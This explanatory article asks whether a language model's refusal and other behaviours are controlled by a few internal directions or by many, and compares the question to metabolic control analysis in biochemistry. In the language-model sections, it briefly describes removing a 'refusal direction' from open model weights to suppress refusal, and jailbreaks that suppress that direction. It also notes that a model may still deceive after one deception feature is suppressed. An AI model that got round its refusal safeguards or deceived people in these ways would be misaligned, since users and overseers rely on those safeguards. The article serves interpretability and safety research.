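# Whether control over a language model's behavior is concentrated in few features or distributed

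## What it means for a feature to control a model's behavior

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The companies behind chat assistants train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on building a bomb. When a model receives such a request, something inside the network makes it likely to refuse before it writes the first word of its reply. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, disagree about what that something is. It may be a single internal quantity, with the model refusing when the quantity is high and complying when it is low. Or the decision may be the sum of hundreds of small contributions, none of which would change the reply by itself. The same question arises for other behaviors, such as admitting ignorance or telling the truth.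 This matters in practice because safety researchers sometimes try to change what a model does by turning a single internal quantity up or down.

### How a transformer computes, and where researchers intervene

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, meaning the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far, the residual stream. The stream does no computation itself, but it is the channel through which the layers affect each other. It has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

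A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens, so that a word early in a request can affect the stream at the end of it. Neurons work on one token at a time: each computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, puts the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector back in proportion to the result. Leaving out some normalization, one layer does this to the stream x:

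x′ = x + heads(x) + neurons(x + heads(x))

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. The model's activations are the numbers it computes along the way, in the stream or in the neurons.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so an early layer's contribution stays there, available to every later layer, until one of them cancels it. A change at one point can therefore reach many downstream components. Some of these may counteract the change. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads remove information from the stream by adding its negative.

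A single neuron is usually a bad place to look for a meaning such as "this request is harmful", because neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. So do attention heads, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore work mostly with directions. A direction is a fixed set of weights on many numbers in the stream, and an activation's value along it is the weighted sum of those numbers. Researchers often find a direction by averaging the activations over inputs that have some property and subtracting the average over inputs that lack it. A feature is a direction, or a single unit, that researchers take to stand for something meaningful, though Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no satisfying formal definition of the term.

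The averaging recipe works only for properties that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to find features without anyone naming them in advance. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than its stream has dimensions if only a few are active at once. An SAE is a second, smaller network. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of values, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its value. These directions form a dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical dictionary has 16 to 128 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions.

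The reconstruction is far from perfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train the SAE. SAEs trained on chats have a good latent for refusing harmful requests, which SAEs trained on general text mostly lack.

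Two interventions recur in almost every experiment. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations while the model runs, or overwrites a latent's value:

x′ = x + αv

The multiplier α sets the dose. Ablation removes a contribution. For a neuron or a head, that means setting its output to zero or to its average. For a direction of length one, it means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

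x′ = x − (v·x)v

Neither operation requires changing the model's weights, so an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the operation and compare the replies.

### Representing, influencing and deciding

Suppose someone finds a direction in a model's activations and labels it "harmful request". They might mean only that an observer could tell from the activations whether a request is harmful. Or they might mean that pushing the activations along the direction changes the reply, or that on ordinary inputs the model refuses because the activations have a high value along this direction. The first claim can be true without the second, just as a car's speedometer needle tracks the speed but bending it doesn't change how fast the car goes. The second can also be true without the third, since a handbrake will stop a car even though drivers ordinarily use the foot brake.

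Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, that tracked whether a loss was still on paper or had been settled, but steering along it did not let them control the model's wagers. They chose this distinction because people take different risks after the two kinds of loss. They computed the direction from 756 pairs of prompts that contrasted an open account with a closed one. On 756 further pairs, the closed-account prompt scored higher along it 91% of the time. Then they steered along the direction while the model chose how much to wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength, and the mean rose slightly whether they pushed toward "closed" or toward "open". They steered at one layer of one model and edited only the last token, so a different intervention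 might have worked. Still, they could not have predicted from the 91% result that this one would fail.

The features most closely aligned with a classifier can also differ from those that most affect the model's behavior. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, that reads truth and falsehood from Gemma 2 9B. They ranked SAE latents by how closely they align with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's own True/False answer is to them. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Even ablating the effective latents mostly pushed answers toward False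 without making them more accurate. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and 4 changed the other way.

Refusal seems to have this structure too. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusing. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusal) could suppress the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful.

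Successful steering is easily mistaken for proof that a feature normally decides a behavior, when it shows only that the feature can influence it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reexamined a latent that earlier researchers had found in Gemma 2 2B. It tends to be active when a question names a person, film, song or city that the model knows nothing about. Steering at the published strength, which adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector, raised the share of such questions that the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When Che and Li instead set the latent to a value near the top of its natural range, at the name only, the rate changed by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the noise. Setting it there to the extreme value reached by the published steering raised the rate by 12 points. So the latent can push the model into declining, but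 at values that none of their unedited questions produced.

To find out what decides the behavior on ordinary inputs, Che and Li paired questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones, and swapped the feature's value between the two. Installation copies the value from the unknown case into the known case. Removal copies it the other way. The score for each is a fraction of the natural difference in how often the model declines:

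installation = (rate for known entities with the new value − their normal rate) / natural difference

removal = (normal rate for unknown entities − their rate with the new value) / natural difference

A feature that alone determined the behavior would score 1 on both tests. Che and Li ran the tests on the latent, on directions they computed by averaging, and on a group of latents that track whether a verb should be singular or plural. For that group, they measured the model's preference between the two verb forms.

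| Feature | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 latents for verb agreement | Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Neither of the latent's scores differs reliably from zero. Copying in the Llama direction makes the model decline nearly as often as it naturally would, but removing it has little effect. This is expected when several components carry the same information, since any one of them can produce the behavior and none is necessary. Compensation, in which changes elsewhere in the network offset an intervention, would produce much the same pattern. The Gemma direction shows the reverse, which is consistent with a behavior that needs several components at once. Only the verb latents score close to 1 on both tests,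 and they are a group of 147 in a tiny model, chosen for one narrow grammatical task.

### Few controllers or many

One view is that a few directions control whether a model refuses a request. The best-known support for it is that *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) suppressed refusal in 13 open chat models by removing one direction in each, and induced refusal by adding it. On this view, hundreds of components, rather than a single neuron, could respond to different signs of harm and all add to the same direction, and the layers that produce the refusal could depend on that direction alone. Control would then be concentrated in that direction even though many components contribute to it. A developer could monitor the direction, or amplify it in a model that complies too readily.

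On the other view, many parts of the model jointly determine a behavior, and any single direction is one contributor or a rough average over several. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, with several refusal components remaining after ablation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reported that ablating the refusal direction in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B coherently reversed only 4% of refusals. Sharkey and colleagues raise the more general possibility that knowledge and capabilities belong to large, overlapping mechanisms. If so, changing one feature will often have little effect, because other parts keep working or compensate. A change large enough to overcome this will probably disrupt whatever else depends on the same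 parts.

Some of this disagreement is about what to count, and a claim that control is concentrated or distributed means little unless it specifies the unit, such as directions or SAE latents. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks the refusal direction of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, into SAE latents, including ones for the opening words of a refusal, apology, official-sounding language and hedging. The same object therefore counts as one direction or at least four latents. Joad and colleagues found a core of latents common to all kinds of refusal plus others specific to each kind, but steering along the directions for different kinds of refusal produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

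Concentrated and distributed control each have advantages and drawbacks for safety. If a single direction controls a behavior, safeguards can be simple, but so can sabotage, because anyone with an open model's weights can delete the direction, as Arditi and colleagues did with a small edit. If many features share control, tampering may be harder, but so is confirming that the model is safe. Suppose a developer suppresses a feature for deception and the model then passes its tests. This is good evidence that the model won't deceive if that feature determines whether it does. But if the feature is one of hundreds that contribute, the others may still produce deception on the next prompt.

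Biochemists faced the same question about enzymes and developed metabolic control analysis, which assigns each enzyme in a chain of reactions a measurable share of the control over the flow through the chain. Nobody appears to have published work applying it to a language model, so any conclusion it suggests about neural networks rests on analogy until experiments on those networks confirm it.

Those experiments measure different things, so the evidence below is organized by method. Attribution uses gradients to estimate how much a tiny change in each unit would move the output. It can cover thousands of units at once, but its estimates are local and can mislead about large changes. Ablation measures how much a behavior weakens when a part of the model is removed, and it understates that part's role when other parts compensate. Steering measures how the model responds when its activations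 are pushed, possibly far outside the range it produces by itself. Zhang and colleagues rate probes as weak evidence of causation, gradients as moderate and direct interventions as strong, but warn that interventions can create artifacts. The strength and location of an intervention also matter, which is why the same latent in Gemma had an effect of 46 percentage points in one of Che and Li's experiments and 1.5 in another.

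## How metabolic control analysis measures control

Cells convert one substance into another through chains of chemical reactions called pathways. An enzyme, a kind of protein, speeds up each reaction, and the substances along the pathway are called metabolites. When the supply of starting material is constant, a pathway usually settles into a steady state, in which reactions produce each intermediate metabolite as fast as they use it up. In a pathway without branches, all the reactions then run at the same rate, called the flux.

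For decades biochemists looked for the one enzyme in each pathway that limits the flux. They mostly picked an enzyme that came after a branch point and catalyzed a practically irreversible reaction, according to DBK Group's *Control coefficients and rate-limiting steps*, an online introduction. They thought this enzyme worked more slowly than the ones downstream and so limited their rate. If they were right, giving a cell more of that enzyme would be enough to make it produce more of the pathway's product.

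At steady state, the reactions in an unbranched pathway all run at the same rate, so looking for the slowest reaction won't identify the limiting enzyme. Measuring the rates in a branched pathway doesn't help much either. Heinrich, Rapoport and Rapoport (1977), in *Metabolic Regulation and Mathematical Models*, point out that a map of the fluxes doesn't show which enzymes are regulatory, or how the fluxes will change when something acts on the pathway. Finding out how much an enzyme matters for the flux requires changing the enzyme and measuring how the flux responds.

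Two groups independently built a theory around that experiment. In Scotland, Henrik Kacser and J. A. Burns published "The Control of Flux" in 1973. In East Germany, Heinrich and Rapoport published "A Linear Steady-State Treatment of Enzymatic Chains" (1974), which introduced a measure called "control strength". Both groups asked how much the flux changes when each enzyme changes a little, instead of which enzyme limits the flux. *Understanding the Control of Metabolism* (Fell, 1997) presents the resulting theory, metabolic control analysis, as the replacement for the "flawed concept" of the rate-limiting step.

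### The flux control coefficient

The central quantity of the theory is the flux control coefficient. If J is the flux and e is the amount of one active enzyme, then the coefficient of that enzyme is

C = (dJ/J) / (de/e) = d ln J / d ln e

C is the percentage change in the flux per one percent change in the enzyme, for small changes and with every other enzyme held constant. If C is 1, the flux rises in proportion to the enzyme, and if C is 0, adding a little more of the enzyme doesn't change the flux.

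A chain of three reactions shows how this works. It converts a starting material into the intermediate S1, then into the intermediate S2, and then into a product. Suppose that the starting material stays at a concentration of 10 and that the cell removes the product at once, so its concentration stays at 0. Suppose also that each reaction can run in both directions, at a rate proportional to the amount of its enzyme and to the difference between the concentrations before and after it. The chain then behaves like three electrical resistors in series:

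J = 10 / (R1 + R2 + R3)

Each R is the resistance of one step and is inversely proportional to the amount of that step's enzyme, so doubling the enzyme halves the resistance. Let the resistances be 5, 3 and 2. The flux is then 10/10 = 1, and the concentrations of S1 and S2 settle at 5 and 2.

Now add 1% to the first enzyme. Its resistance falls from 5 to about 4.95, the total falls from 10 to about 9.95, and the flux rises by about 0.5%. The first enzyme therefore has a coefficient of 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 for the second enzyme and 0.2 for the third. In this chain, each coefficient is simply the step's resistance divided by the total resistance:

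C1 = R1 / (R1 + R2 + R3)

The first enzyme has half of the control, more than either of the other two, which share the rest. A biochemist of the 1960s might have called the first enzyme rate-limiting, despite the control the other two have.

Experimenters who cannot change the amount of an enzyme may use an inhibitor instead. To make the results comparable, *Metabolic control analysis in a nutshell* (Hofmeyr, 2001) defines the coefficient as the response of the whole system divided by the local response. The local response is how much the intervention would change the rate of the targeted reaction if all the metabolite concentrations stayed fixed. Suppose a dose of inhibitor would slow the third reaction by 2% at fixed concentrations, and the flux falls by 0.4% once the chain has settled. The coefficient is 0.4/2 = 0.2, the same value that changing the amount of enzyme gives. This works only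 if the inhibitor acts on that reaction alone.

### Why the coefficients add up to one

The coefficients 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 1, as the flux control coefficients of all the steps in a pathway always do, whether or not the resistor formula applies. Kacser and Burns, and Heinrich and Rapoport, found this result, which is called the summation theorem. The simplest argument for it, which appears in lecture slides from Stellenbosch University (2026) and elsewhere, is a thought experiment in which all the reaction rates change by the same factor at once.

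Suppose someone increases the amount of every enzyme in the chain by 1%. The first reaction then makes S1 faster by 1%, and the second uses it up faster by 1%, so the concentration of S1 doesn't change. The same is true of S2. Because neither concentration changes, the reactions don't speed up or slow down any further, and the flux rises by exactly 1%.

The control coefficients must give the same answer. For small changes, the effects of the three enzymes add up, so the flux rises by C1 × 1% + C2 × 1% + C3 × 1%. It follows that

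C1 + C2 + C3 = 1

The argument works for a pathway of any length and, with a little extra work, for a branched one. It assumes that each reaction rate is proportional to the amount of its enzyme, which DBK Group notes is true of many enzymes within a certain range of concentrations. Under this assumption, the flux is a homogeneous function of degree one in the enzyme amounts, and the formal proof uses that property.

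The control coefficients for the flux add up to 1, but those for other outcomes can have a different total. In the thought experiment, the concentration of S1 doesn't change, so the coefficients for that concentration must add up to 0. In the example they are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. More of the first enzyme raises S1 by supplying more of it, while more of the second or third enzyme drains it.

The sum also has to cover every step that affects the flux, including any in linked pathways. DBK Group says that for a whole cell it would in principle cover every metabolic reaction. An experimenter who measured only the first two enzymes in the example would get a total of 0.8, and could infer from the theorem that something unmeasured accounts for the remaining 0.2, but not what it is.

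### Elasticities and the connectivity theorem

The summation theorem fixes the total but doesn't explain why the first enzyme has more control than the third. The explanation lies in how strongly each reaction responds to the metabolites around it, which biochemists measure with elasticities. *Tracing regulatory routes in metabolism using generalised supply-demand analysis* defines an elasticity as the relative change in one reaction's rate v per relative change in something that affects that rate directly, such as the concentration x of a metabolite:

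ε = ∂ ln v / ∂ ln x

The curly ∂ means that everything else stays fixed, so an elasticity is a local property. A biochemist could in principle measure it on one enzyme in a test tube if the conditions matched those in the cell. A control coefficient is a property of the system, because it depends on how all the other reactions adjust.

In the example, S1 is the product of the first reaction and the raw material of the second. If S1 rises by 1% while everything else stays fixed, the first reaction slows by 1%, because more product speeds up the reverse reaction, and the second reaction speeds up by about 1.67%. Their elasticities for S1 are therefore −1 and 1.67. For S2, the second reaction has an elasticity of −0.67 and the third has an elasticity of 1.

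The connectivity theorem links these numbers to control. Take any metabolite, multiply each reaction's control coefficient by its elasticity toward that metabolite, and the products add up to zero:

C1ε1 + C2ε2 + C3ε3 = 0

For S1 this gives 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1.67 = 0, with no term for the third reaction because it doesn't respond to S1. For S2 it gives 0.3 × (−0.67) + 0.2 × 1 = 0.

To see why, suppose that S1 rises by 1% and someone adjusts the enzymes to cancel the effect on each reaction. They add 1% to the first enzyme, which S1 has slowed, and take 1.67% from the second, which S1 has sped up. Every reaction then runs at its old rate, so the chain is again at steady state, with 1% more S1 and the same flux. Since the two enzyme changes have no net effect on the flux, the control coefficients must be such that the 0.5% the first change would add equals the 0.5% the second would take away.

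The theorem means that, of two neighboring steps, the one that responds less to the metabolite between them has more control over the flux. An enzyme that responds strongly to metabolite concentrations adjusts its rate to match its neighbors'. Adding more of it shifts those concentrations a little, which largely undoes the effect on the flux. If an enzyme hardly responds to the concentrations, the other enzymes adjust to its rate.

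In an unbranched chain, the two theorems together determine all the control coefficients from the elasticities. The connectivity theorem gives C1 = 1.67 × C2 for S1 and C3 = 0.67 × C2 for S2. The three coefficients must add up to 1, so C2 is 0.3, C1 is 0.5 and C3 is 0.2. A biochemist can therefore work out how much each reaction controls the flux from local measurements alone, but the measurements must cover every reaction, because one missing elasticity can change all the coefficients.

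Suppose, for instance, that S1 inhibits the first enzyme more strongly than in the example, so that the first elasticity is −4 instead of −1, while the flux, the concentrations and the other elasticities stay the same. The coefficients become 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32. The first enzyme has lost more than half of its control, but measuring only the flux and the concentrations would not reveal the change.

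de Atauri, Foguet and Cascante (2023), in *Control analysis in the identification of key enzymes driving metabolic adaptations*, examined this effect in a computer model of the first four reactions of glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down sugar, in mouse muscle. In one version, the first metabolite inhibited the first enzyme. In others, the second or third metabolite did so, or none did. They adjusted each version to have the same flux and concentrations. They concluded that the layout of the reactions is not enough to predict how control is distributed, because feedback and other details of how the enzymes work can shift it in unexpected ways.

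Strong feedback inhibition by a pathway's own products therefore lowers an enzyme's control coefficient, even though many biochemists would regard that enzyme as the one that regulates the pathway. *Biochemical Systems Theory and Metabolic Control*, a critique from a rival school of modeling, objects that Kacser and a colleague, Porteous, use "control" confusingly. Textbooks use the word for the mechanism that adjusts the flux, while a control coefficient measures what engineers call parameter sensitivity. The objection doesn't affect the mathematics, but the warning about the word is fair, because an enzyme with a low control coefficient may still be where the cell adjusts the pathway.

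### What happens after a large change

A control coefficient describes the effect of a small change. Large changes redistribute control, as the three-step chain shows. Doubling the first enzyme cuts its resistance from 5 to 2.5. The total resistance falls to 7.5, and the flux rises by a third, to 10/7.5, or about 1.33. The first step now accounts for 2.5/7.5 of the resistance, so its coefficient drops to 0.33. The coefficients of the other two steps rise to 0.40 and 0.27, even though their enzymes have not changed.

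| Change to the enzymes | Flux | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First enzyme doubled | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| First enzyme × 10 | 1.82 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| First enzyme unlimited | 2.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| All three doubled | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Third enzyme cut to a tenth | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

Even an unlimited amount of the first enzyme can only double the flux, because the other two enzymes' resistances of 3 and 2 remain. Doubling all three enzymes also doubles the flux, with far less protein, and leaves the metabolite concentrations and control coefficients unchanged.

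*Intelligent host engineering for metabolic flux optimisation in biotechnology* describes the typical relationship between flux and the amount of one enzyme as a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. The example follows such a curve. The enzyme's control coefficient is high on the steep part and low on the flat part, so it can be near 1 in a cell that makes little of the enzyme and near 0 in a cell that makes a lot. In some real pathways the curve eventually turns down, for example because making so much of one protein burdens the cell.

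De Atauri and colleagues show what happens when someone ignores the redistribution and treats a coefficient as constant. The prediction for an enzyme that changes by a factor f is then

new flux / old flux ≈ f^C

This predicts that doubling the first enzyme raises the flux by 41%, not far from the true 33%. It also predicts that cutting the third enzyme to a tenth lowers the flux by 37%, but the true fall is 64%.

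Small and Kacser (1993) found a formula that does better. It applies to unbranched chains in which the reaction rates are linear in the metabolite concentrations, as they are in the example:

new flux / old flux = 1 / (1 − C(f − 1)/f)

C is the coefficient before the change. The formula follows from the resistances. Multiplying an enzyme by f removes a fraction (f − 1)/f of its resistance, which was a fraction C of the total, so the total resistance falls by a fraction C(f − 1)/f. With C = 0.5 and f = 2, the flux rises to 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, as before. When several enzymes change at once, the formula uses the sum of their C(f − 1)/f terms.

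As f grows without limit, the formula approaches 1/(1 − C), which is the most that adding more of a single enzyme can multiply the flux. With a coefficient of 0.1, the flux can rise by at most 11%, and with 0.2 by at most 25%. To double the flux, an enzyme needs a coefficient of at least 0.5. Real enzymes often become saturated, meaning that more raw material doesn't speed them up. Their rates are then not linear in the concentrations, so the formula may be off, but it is still a better guide than assuming that the coefficient stays constant.

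Changing several enzymes together can affect the flux much more than changing one. In the example, an unlimited amount of the first enzyme multiplies the flux by 2, and an unlimited amount of the second multiplies it by 1.43. Unlimited amounts of both multiply it by 5, well above the product of the separate effects, because the resistance at each enzyme limits the gain from increasing the other alone.

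The summation theorem also fails for large changes. *Energetics of Glucose Metabolism*, which tested 1% changes in a simulation of glycolysis, notes that the total of coefficients measured from finite changes approaches 1 only as the changes approach zero. In the three-step chain, 1% increases give a total of 0.99. If an experimenter instead doubles each enzyme in turn and divides the relative change in flux by the relative change in the enzyme, the results are 0.33, 0.18 and 0.11, which total 0.62. Halving each enzyme in turn gives a total of 1.46. Removing each one gives 1 every time, for a total of 3.

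### Necessity and control

The third enzyme has the lowest coefficient in the chain, 0.2. Yet reducing it to a tenth cuts the flux by nearly two thirds, and removing it completely stops the flux. Removing either of the other two also stops the flux, since the chain cannot make any product with a link missing. All three enzymes are therefore equally necessary, but they have very different amounts of control.

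So if removing an enzyme makes the flux collapse, the pathway needs that enzyme, but the enzyme doesn't necessarily determine how fast the pathway normally runs. Removing an enzyme with a low control coefficient can still stop the pathway, even though adding more of it would raise the flux very little. No amount of the third enzyme, for example, could raise the flux by more than 25%.

A part can also have considerable control without being necessary. Some reactions have two enzymes that do the same job. In muscle, for example, two forms of the enzyme hexokinase catalyze the first step of glycolysis, and de Atauri and colleagues included both in one version of their model. Suppose the first step in the three-step chain has two such enzymes, each carrying half of the flux. Each then has a coefficient of 0.25, half of the step's 0.5. Removing one doubles the step's resistance from 5 to 10, but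 the flux falls by only a third. The pathway can run with only one of the two, yet each has more control than the third step's enzyme, which is necessary.

Neither kind of measurement can replace the other, because they involve different changes to the same system. Removing an enzyme completely shows whether the pathway can function without it, while changing its activity slightly shows how much it affects the flux under normal conditions.

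### When a share of control is not a percentage

The coefficients can be read as percentages in the three-step chain, where the first enzyme has 50% of the control. DBK Group also describes flux control coefficients this way. This reading can fail in a branched pathway, because some coefficients may be negative and others greater than 1.

In a hypothetical pathway, a reaction supplies a metabolite at a rate of 10, regardless of the metabolite's concentration. A saturated major branch consumes 8, and a minor branch consumes the remaining 2. Adding 1% to the supply enzyme raises the supply to 10.1. Because the major branch is saturated, the extra 0.1 all goes to the minor branch and raises its flux by 5%, from 2 to 2.1. The supply enzyme therefore has a coefficient of 5 for the minor flux. Adding 1% to the major branch's enzyme instead diverts 0.08 from the minor branch and lowers its flux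 by 4%, so that enzyme's coefficient is −4. The minor branch's own enzyme has a coefficient of 0, because adding more of it only lowers the metabolite's concentration until the branch again consumes what the major branch leaves.

The three coefficients still add up to 1, as the theorem requires, but it would make no sense to say that the supply enzyme has 500% of the control. The total no longer indicates how large the individual effects are, because large positive and negative coefficients can cancel. Where branches compete for the same material, each coefficient is still a valid measurement of its enzyme's effect on the flux, but it can't be read as a share of the control.

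Even when no coefficient is negative, the summation theorem doesn't imply that the enzymes share control evenly, or at all. Coefficients of 1, 0 and 0 also add up to 1. The three-step chain would have these coefficients if the first enzyme didn't respond to S1. Its elasticity to S1 would then be zero, so by the connectivity theorem the other two enzymes would have no control. The first enzyme would be rate-limiting in the old sense. DBK Group calls this case "theoretically not impossible" but very improbable, and adds that such an enzyme would lose its control as its amount increased.

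If no coefficient is negative, the theorem limits how many enzymes can have a lot of control. At most ten can have a coefficient of 0.1 or more, however long the pathway is, and at most one can have a coefficient above 0.5. In a pathway of 20 enzymes, the average coefficient is 0.05 whether all 20 contribute equally or one has all the control. To find out which of these cases real pathways resemble, biochemists had to change the enzymes in living cells and measure the flux.

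## What experiments on enzymes found

Yeast breaks sugar down by glycolysis and turns the result into ethanol. Biochemists long believed that one enzyme, phosphofructokinase, limited the rate of the whole process. It catalyzes an early, practically irreversible step, and other molecules in the cell can raise or lower its activity. Yeast ferments much faster within minutes of receiving glucose. According to *The impact of metabolism on the adaptation of organisms to environmental change*, researchers originally attributed this speedup almost entirely to the activation of phosphofructokinase.

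### Adding more of one enzyme

Heinisch engineered yeast with 3.5 times the usual amount of phosphofructokinase, and the rate of ethanol production didn't change. In 1989 Schaaff, Heinisch and Zimmermann extended the test to eight enzymes of glycolysis and fermentation. They put each gene on a piece of DNA that yeast carries in many copies, which raised the enzymes' activities to between 3.7 and 13.9 times the normal level. None of the eight increased the rate of ethanol formation, and raising enzymes in pairs didn't either, in the two pairs they tried, one of which included phosphofructokinase. *Effect of the cancer specific shorter form of human 6-phosphofructo-1-kinase* lists later attempts that also failed, including one that raised both phosphofructokinase and the enzyme that makes its activator.

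These results are strong evidence that none of the eight enzymes is rate-limiting, but some could still have modest shares of control. By a rough estimate from Small and Kacser's formula, even the smallest increase, 3.7-fold, would have raised the flux by 57% for an enzyme with a coefficient of 0.5, which would have been hard to overlook, but by only 4% for an enzyme with a coefficient of 0.05, which measurement error could easily hide. The burden of making extra protein can also hide a gain. *The return of metabolism*, a review of glycolysis, reports that in the bacterium *Zymomonas mobilis*, extra amounts of the first three glycolytic enzymes raised the flux at first, but still larger amounts canceled the gain.

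The experiment also doesn't show that the eight enzymes share the control. If all eight coefficients are near zero, the summation theorem implies that the control must lie in steps the experimenters didn't change. Candidates include sugar uptake and the cell's use of ATP, the molecule that carries energy from glycolysis to the rest of the cell. The experiment doesn't rule out that just one of those steps has most of the control.

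Extra phosphofructokinase can speed up the breakdown of sugar under some conditions. In *Effects of overexpression of phosphofructokinase on glycolysis in the yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Davies and Brindle raised the enzyme fivefold and measured the flux through glycolysis with and without oxygen. The flux didn't change without oxygen, but with oxygen, when yeast normally breaks down sugar more slowly, it rose to the level of yeast without oxygen.

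An experiment on rat liver cells was a clearer success. Hexokinase and glucokinase are two enzymes that catalyze the same first step of glycolysis. Researchers used a virus to add the gene for one or the other to the cells, which raised that enzyme's activity six- to sevenfold at a high glucose concentration. Extra glucokinase tripled the flux to lactate, the end product, while extra hexokinase left it unchanged. The results differed because the product of this first step strongly inhibits hexokinase but not glucokinase, which fits the connectivity theorem.

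### Measuring each enzyme's share

Showing that several enzymes share control requires finding several coefficients above zero in the same pathway. Flint and colleagues (1981), working in Kacser's laboratory, found them in the pathway that makes the amino acid arginine in the bread mold *Neurospora crassa*. The mold's cells contain many nuclei, so the researchers could set an enzyme's activity at many levels between none and normal by mixing spores that had a working copy of its gene with spores that had a disabled copy, in different ratios. They plotted the flux against the activity for four enzymes and found coefficients between 0.02 and 0.2. The four together had about a quarter of the control.

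Flint and colleagues didn't find out where the other three quarters of the control lay. A later experiment on the same pathway suggests that much of it lay outside the pathway's own enzymes. Roughly tripling the enzymes raised the flux by only 14%, and a mutation that cut them to about a third lowered it by 16%. Small and Kacser's formula gives a joint control coefficient of about 0.18 from the increase and 0.10 from the decrease. These estimates are rough, because arginine inhibits an early enzyme of the pathway and the formula assumes simpler kinetics. Still, if the enzymes together had all the control, tripling them would have tripled the flux. One possible explanation is that the mold's demand for arginine to build proteins largely sets the rate.

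Oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which mitochondria use oxygen to make ATP, is easier to study step by step because specific inhibitors exist for many of its enzymes and transporters. Experimenters add small doses of an inhibitor and measure how steeply the flux initially falls. Several steps have substantial control coefficients, in proportions that differ between tissues. In heart and kidney, most of the control lies in the steps that make and export ATP. In liver and brain, control is split between those steps and the ones that consume oxygen. In mitochondria from one rat liver tumor, the transporter that exchanges ATP for its precursor was nearly rate-limiting, although other steps had some control too. Many of these coefficients are probably too high, because researchers analyzed reversible inhibitors as if they bound irreversibly.

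Other experiments found that an enzyme can be necessary yet have little control. Andersen and colleagues varied the amount of lactate dehydrogenase, the enzyme that makes lactic acid, in the cheese bacterium *Lactococcus lactis*. The flux to lactate fell only in strains with a tenth or less of the normal amount, so the enzyme has practically no control over that flux in normal bacteria, although they cannot do without it. Drug researchers found the same pattern in the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, which depend on trypanothione reductase to survive attack by the host's immune cells. *Leishmania* with less than 15% of the enzyme's normal activity could not survive inside those cells, yet parasites with 10 to 14 times the normal amount were no more resistant to oxidative stress than ordinary ones. A drug that targets such an enzyme must block nearly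 all of it to work.

### Raising many enzymes together

The yeast pathway for tryptophan, another amino acid, has five enzymes. Researchers first varied the amount of one enzyme at a time, using yeast with four copies of each gene and changing how many copies worked. Neither raising nor lowering the amount of a single enzyme noticeably changed the flux. Tryptophan inhibits the first enzyme of its pathway, and this feedback matched production to the cell's needs. When the researchers made tryptophan scarce, the inhibition lifted and the pathway could make about three times as much as the cell was using.

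Niederberger and colleagues (1992) then raised all five enzymes at once, about 23-fold, and the flux rose about ninefold. Other steps, such as the supply of starting material, must have kept the flux from rising as much as the enzymes. Raising many enzymes doesn't always increase flux this much. In *Simultaneous genomic overexpression of seven glycolytic enzymes in the yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2000), Hauf and colleagues put the genes for all seven enzymes of lower glycolysis and fermentation under the same genetic switch. Overproducing these enzymes raised ethanol production by only 21% after two hours. Phosphofructokinase, which was not among the seven, fell by 10 to 20%, which may have hidden part of the effect.

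The number of enzymes therefore matters less than which ones, and by how much each one changes. Kacser and Acerenza (1993) worked out a recipe for this. First choose the new flux for every step, so that each metabolite's production still equals its consumption. Then multiply each enzyme by the ratio of the new flux to the old:

factor for each enzyme = new flux through its step / old flux through its step

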